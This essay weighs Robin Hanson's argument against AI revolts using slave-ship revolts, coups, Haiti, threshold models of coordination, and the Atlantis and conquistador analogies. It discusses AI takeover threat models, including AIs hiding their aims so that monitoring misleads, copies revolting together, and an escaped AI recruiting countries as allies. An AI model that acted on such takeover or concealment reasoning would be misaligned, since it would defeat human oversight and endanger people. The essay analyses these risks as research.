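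Competition drives this process, though Hanson counts on it to protect people. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Competition among sellers protects people with money to spend, and competition among employers protects people whose work is worth buying, but neither does much for someone with no savings whose labour is worth less than an AI's. Hanson largely accepts this danger, so the argument doesn't refute his claim about revolts, though it is a reason not to be reassured by it.

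It is debatable whether the outcome would be an AI takeover, since humans might have agreed to each step. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could provoke voters or governments to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult, because companies that profit from AI could spend their gains to influence policy and public opinion.

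The insurance that Hanson recommends would replace lost income, but not the bargaining power that people now have as workers and taxpayers. People would also still need courts willing to make the insurers pay.

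## What past revolts, coups and conquests show

Hanson's case assumes that grabby revolutions are rare among humans and that whatever keeps them rare would also restrain AIs. History supports only part of this. Slaves revolted fairly often and almost always failed, while coup attempts by army officers have succeeded about half the time. The winners of revolts and conquests have sometimes killed or robbed the losers and sometimes left them most of what they had.

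### How often people revolt

The best figures come from Atlantic slave ships, because each voyage is a separate case and records survive for many of them. Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson (2001), in *The Costs of Coercion*, found that about 8.6 percent of slave ships returning to the French port of Nantes had experienced a revolt or an attack. They estimated that some form of insurrection occurred on 8 to 10 percent of all slave voyages.

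Richardson counted at least 485 collective acts of violence between about 1650 and 1860, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery*. Captives on board carried out 392 of them, and Africans who were apparently free carried out the other 93, attacking from the shore.

PsyPost's *The collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts* gives a much lower figure, about 2 percent of voyages, and calls it the most reliable. Missing records probably explain most of the difference. Richardson's 392 revolts come to about 1.5 percent of the 27,000 voyages in the shipping data, but this calculation counts every voyage without a surviving report of revolt as peaceful. Richardson allowed for missing records and estimated a share of up to 10 percent for the period around the eighteenth century, when nine-tenths of the known revolts occurred. Macmillan's *Patterns of the Slave Trade*, a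 textbook page, applies the 10 percent to "major" rebellions on all voyages from 1501 to 1866, which goes beyond what the historians estimated.

Even 2 percent is a lot for people in chains who faced torture if they failed. It is evidence against the view, which Hanson does not hold, that slavery proves the oppressed don't revolt.

Large revolts on land were less common. Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources* calls them rare and describes working slowly and running away as more usual forms of resistance. Some runaways built free communities, the largest of which, Palmares in Brazil, had 10,000 or more people and lasted most of the seventeenth century. The historian Eugene Genovese writes in *From Rebellion to Revolution* that many revolts and wars by runaways aimed to escape slave society. That aim is close to Hanson's mild revolution, so only some slave revolts are evidence about grabby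 revolutions.

People who attempt coups already hold posts inside the state. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. They counted 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, or seven or eight a year. Later updates added a few dozen more.

### How often they succeed

Nearly all revolts on slave ships ended in death on board or recapture. Behrendt and his co-authors found that even when captives took a ship and got it back to Africa, African slavers often seized the ship and sold the captives again. This fits Hanson's view that rebels who beat their own master still have to deal with everyone else.

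Failed revolts could still do lasting damage to the slave trade. Traders took precautions against revolts, such as doubling their crews, and Richardson estimates that the extra cost kept about a million Africans from being shipped over the history of the trade. On the island of São Tomé, a rebel leader named Amador failed to take the capital with 5,000 men. Even so, planters gave up slave-based sugar production there afterwards, according to Literary Hub's *How Indigenous West African Communities Resisted the European Slave Trade*.

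Haiti is the main case of a large slave revolt that won. Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791, defeated three European powers and founded the first Black republic, as Understanding Slavery's *Resistance and Rebellion* recounts. They fought for more than twelve years before gaining independence in 1804. It helped that slaves made up close to nine-tenths of the population, that France was in the middle of its own revolution, and that Spain armed some of the rebels against the French. Yellow fever later destroyed much of the army Napoleon sent in 1802.

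Coups succeed far more often. In Powell and Thyne's data, 227 of the 457 attempts succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least seven days. An AI takeover would have to last much longer. Plotters inside an army can use its weapons and chain of command, and they don't need most of the army to want the coup. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that plotters succeed mainly by convincing other officers that the coup has already succeeded, which is why they head for the radio station.

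An AI that ran an army's communications would hold a position more like an officer's than a captive's, so officers' higher success rate may be the better guide to what it could do. If it succeeded, it would control one army, and Hanson would answer that other countries have armies too.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argues that AIs in training have to perform well wherever humans can check their work, even when the task is to plan defences against an AI revolt. No human rebel has faced this obstacle, and he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it makes the AIs' situation "wildly harder than any historical human revolution or coup or civil war". He also thinks AIs would have advantages that human rebels lacked, such as high intelligence and weak computer security to exploit. At the time he put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five.

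### What the winners do to the losers

Haiti's revolution was grabby in Hanson's sense, and very violent at the end. In 1804 its ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of most of the remaining French, several thousand people, and the new state took over their estates. The Haitians had good reason to distrust any promise of peace, because Napoleon had restored slavery elsewhere in the French empire. This supports Hanson's warning that enslaving AIs could lead to great destruction.

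Haiti was also punished for its successful revolt. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs in compensation. Hanson expects punishment to deter revolts, but this punishment came from a foreign power that the rebels had not conquered, and AIs that had taken over the whole world would face no such power.

The Russian Revolution tests the idea that robbing property owners ruins the robbers. Assadi told Filan that after the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. The Bolsheviks had expected the opposite, and Lenin predicted that Russia would have the greatest state in the world within six months. The prospect of ruin deters rebels only if they foresee it. The Bolsheviks also kept power despite the ruin, and their party held it for about seventy years.

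### Why a long calm proves little

Hanson says little about why coordination is hard, but a model the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 helps explain it. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

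If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody else would join a lone rebel, so the revolt would end with one participant. The two crowds are almost equally willing to revolt, and an observer who interviewed everybody would struggle to tell them apart.

The economist Timur Kuran added that people living under a dangerous regime hide their discontent, so nobody knows the thresholds, including those who want to revolt. Kuran used this to explain why the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised both dissidents and governments. If AIs could hide their aims in the same way, years of good behaviour would be little evidence that a revolt was far off. That would weaken the case for Hanson's advice to wait and monitor concrete systems.

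Revolts on slave ships offer a rough test of how much coordination matters. Marcum and Skarbek (2014), in *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?*, examined 5,946 voyages from 1750 to 1775. They argue that captives were tempted to free-ride, since all would gain from a successful revolt but only those who fought would risk torture. As this theory predicts, revolts were more common on ships with fewer captives, where it was easier to see who was holding back. Captives who shared a language and culture also found it easier to act together, so captains bought people from different regions to prevent this. Goldstein's proposal to build AIs on many different designs also relies on differences making it harder to coordinate.

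Coordination does not explain everything in the data. Revolts were also more common on ships that carried fewer men. Marcum and Skarbek explain this by free-riding, but Behrendt and his co-authors point out that crews thought women docile and often kept them near the weapons, which the women could pass to the rebels. Region also made a large difference. Captives from Upper Guinea were about 10 percent of all captives but accounted for 40 percent of the revolts, while those from the Congo basin and Angola were nearly half of all captives but accounted for only 10 percent of the revolts, a roughly twentyfold difference per captive.

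Rebels also have to stay together once a revolt has started. *The Problem of Solidarity in Insurgent Collective Action* (Pfaff, Hechter and Corcoran, 2016) examines the Nore mutiny of 1797, in which the crews of some British warships held out much longer than others. The leaders kept crews loyal by watching them, punishing those who wavered and controlling what news they heard.

Neither Granovetter nor Hanson applied thresholds to AIs, but in the model, identical copies of one AI in the same situation share one threshold, so either all of them revolt or none do. If the threshold is 0, they all revolt at once, but if it is 10, even a million copies do nothing, because each would join only after ten others had.

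The result changes when copies are mixed with other agents. Suppose 60 copies share a threshold of 20, and 40 other agents have thresholds from 0 to 39. The others join one by one until 20 are acting. All 60 copies then join together, and the remaining 20 agents follow. If the copies' threshold were 41 instead, the revolt would stop at 40 agents. A small change in one model's disposition, perhaps from a single round of training, would then determine whether all 60 copies join.

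Real copies would work on different tasks and see different things, so their thresholds would vary a little. They might also reason that the other copies will decide exactly as they do, in which case none would need to wait for another to move first. The uniformity helps developers in one way, because they can learn about all the copies by testing one. But the test has to resemble a real chance to revolt closely enough that the AI would act the same way in both.

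### Which past cases resemble AI

These figures are useful only if AIs belong in the same reference class as slaves and officers, meaning the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is. Kokotajlo doubts that they do. In the LessWrong thread on Hanson's 2022 post, he told Hanson that they were reasoning from different parts of history, Hanson from "the steam engine and other bits of machinery" and Kokotajlo from colonial conquests and revolutions.

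Kokotajlo also wanted to argue about a detailed story, so he offered his own, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), and challenged Hanson to say where it became implausible. Hanson saw nothing in it that called for preparing in advance. Kokotajlo replied that the catastrophe would come in the part he hadn't written, probably in 2027 or 2028. Hanson then raised his doubts about an AI coalition.

#### Atlantis

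Kokotajlo answered with a thought experiment. In 1500, European explorers find Atlantis, an island empire with the technology of ancient Greece and cliffs that no army can climb. Europeans can enter only with permission, so they come as traders, craftsmen, servants and slaves. Atlantean law forbids natives from learning European languages or understanding European ideas. Natives may use guns but can't know how to make them, just as humans might use what AIs invent without being able to contribute to the research. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the natives 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in control.

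The story includes much of what Hanson relies on. The European newcomers arrive gradually, start out as servants and work inside the existing economy. But the story is fiction, so it shows what Kokotajlo expects, not what has happened. The Europeans also share a homeland and a language that the law forbids natives to learn. A defender of Hanson could say that Atlantis made the mistake he warns against by keeping the two groups apart instead of letting them mix. Kokotajlo could reply that the language law only represents a gap in ability, which no amount of mixing would close.

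Hawaii is a fairly close real-world parallel to Atlantis. Foreign planters and advisers gained control of much of the kingdom's economy in the nineteenth century, and in 1893 a small group of mostly American and European residents overthrew the queen. The new government took the crown's lands but did not exterminate the Hawaiians. The plotters also had outside help, since US marines had landed in Honolulu.

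Kokotajlo thinks rivalry among the newcomers would not save the natives. He imagines a "Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe who expects treaties and the European balance of power to protect his people, and is disastrously wrong. European powers often fought one another and still divided up much of the world. Siam, now Thailand, is a partial counterexample. It stayed independent partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies, though it had to give up territory to both.

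#### The conquistadors

The conquest of Mexico is harder for Hanson to dismiss, because it is a real event. According to Shulman, a small Spanish force had better weapons and could win local battles, but the Aztecs' numbers would have defeated it without allies. Peoples who resented Aztec rule joined the Spaniards and supplied the overwhelming majority of the army. After the victory, the Spaniards gradually subjugated their allies too.

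Kokotajlo's 2020 piece for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, adds the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. By 1513, Afonso had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers plus local allies. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes such conquests as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror starts small and each victory brings allies for the next battle. In Granovetter's terms, each victory meets another group's threshold for joining, so the conqueror never needs everyone to join at once.

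The important lesson for AI is that the partners in a takeover could be human. Shulman imagines an escaped AI offering advanced technology to countries that have fallen behind, in return for server farms and factories. AIs would then not have to coordinate with one another, because human rivalries would lead some countries to help them. Hanson allows for such allies, but his reasons for doubting a revolt are mostly about what the AIs themselves would fear.

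Hanson's defenders can reasonably reply that no Spaniards fought for the Aztecs, whereas in his scenario both sides of any conflict have AIs of similar strength. Smallpox also killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war. The conquistadors' allies had never seen what happened to earlier allies, but governments today can read about it.

However, rivalry among the Spaniards did little to help the people they conquered. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent an army to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited most of its men. In Peru, Pizarro's followers fought a civil war with those of his partner Almagro, but the Incas still could not win back their empire.

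#### Tasmania

Assadi thinks Tasmania is the closest match to what people fear from AI. The island had been isolated from Australia for about 10,000 years, and its small population had lost many technologies by the time British settlers arrived in the early nineteenth century. The Tasmanians had no central government for the settlers to negotiate with. Settlers and Tasmanian family bands killed each other in scattered fights, and the colonists eventually moved the survivors to a smaller island, where most of them died. No Tasmanian language survived, though some people today descend from Tasmanian women and seal hunters.

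This case involved a huge gap in ability, like the one many critics expect between AIs and humans. It also needed no coordinated revolt, since the settlers acted in small groups with little planning. Assadi answers that the gap was there from the start and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He expects humans and AIs to have shared one for a long time before any such gap opens.

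Assadi adds that conquerors seldom take everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. The Mongols had planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. But these conquerors spared people who were useful to them, since Aztec nobles made Mexico easier to govern and Chinese farmers paid taxes. The settlers in Tasmania wanted land for grazing and had little use for the Tasmanians, and humans in an economy run by AIs might be in the same position.

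The Cherokees are another problem for Assadi. They adopted modern farming and a government modelled on that of the United States, so they were well on the way to joining the same system. Settlers took their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson broke the government's agreements with them. Assadi considers this irrational, because it taught tribes further west never to trust the United States. He suggests that AIs might police one another to prevent such thefts, as the government should have policed the settlers. Filan replied that the United States would have found it hard to police Jackson.
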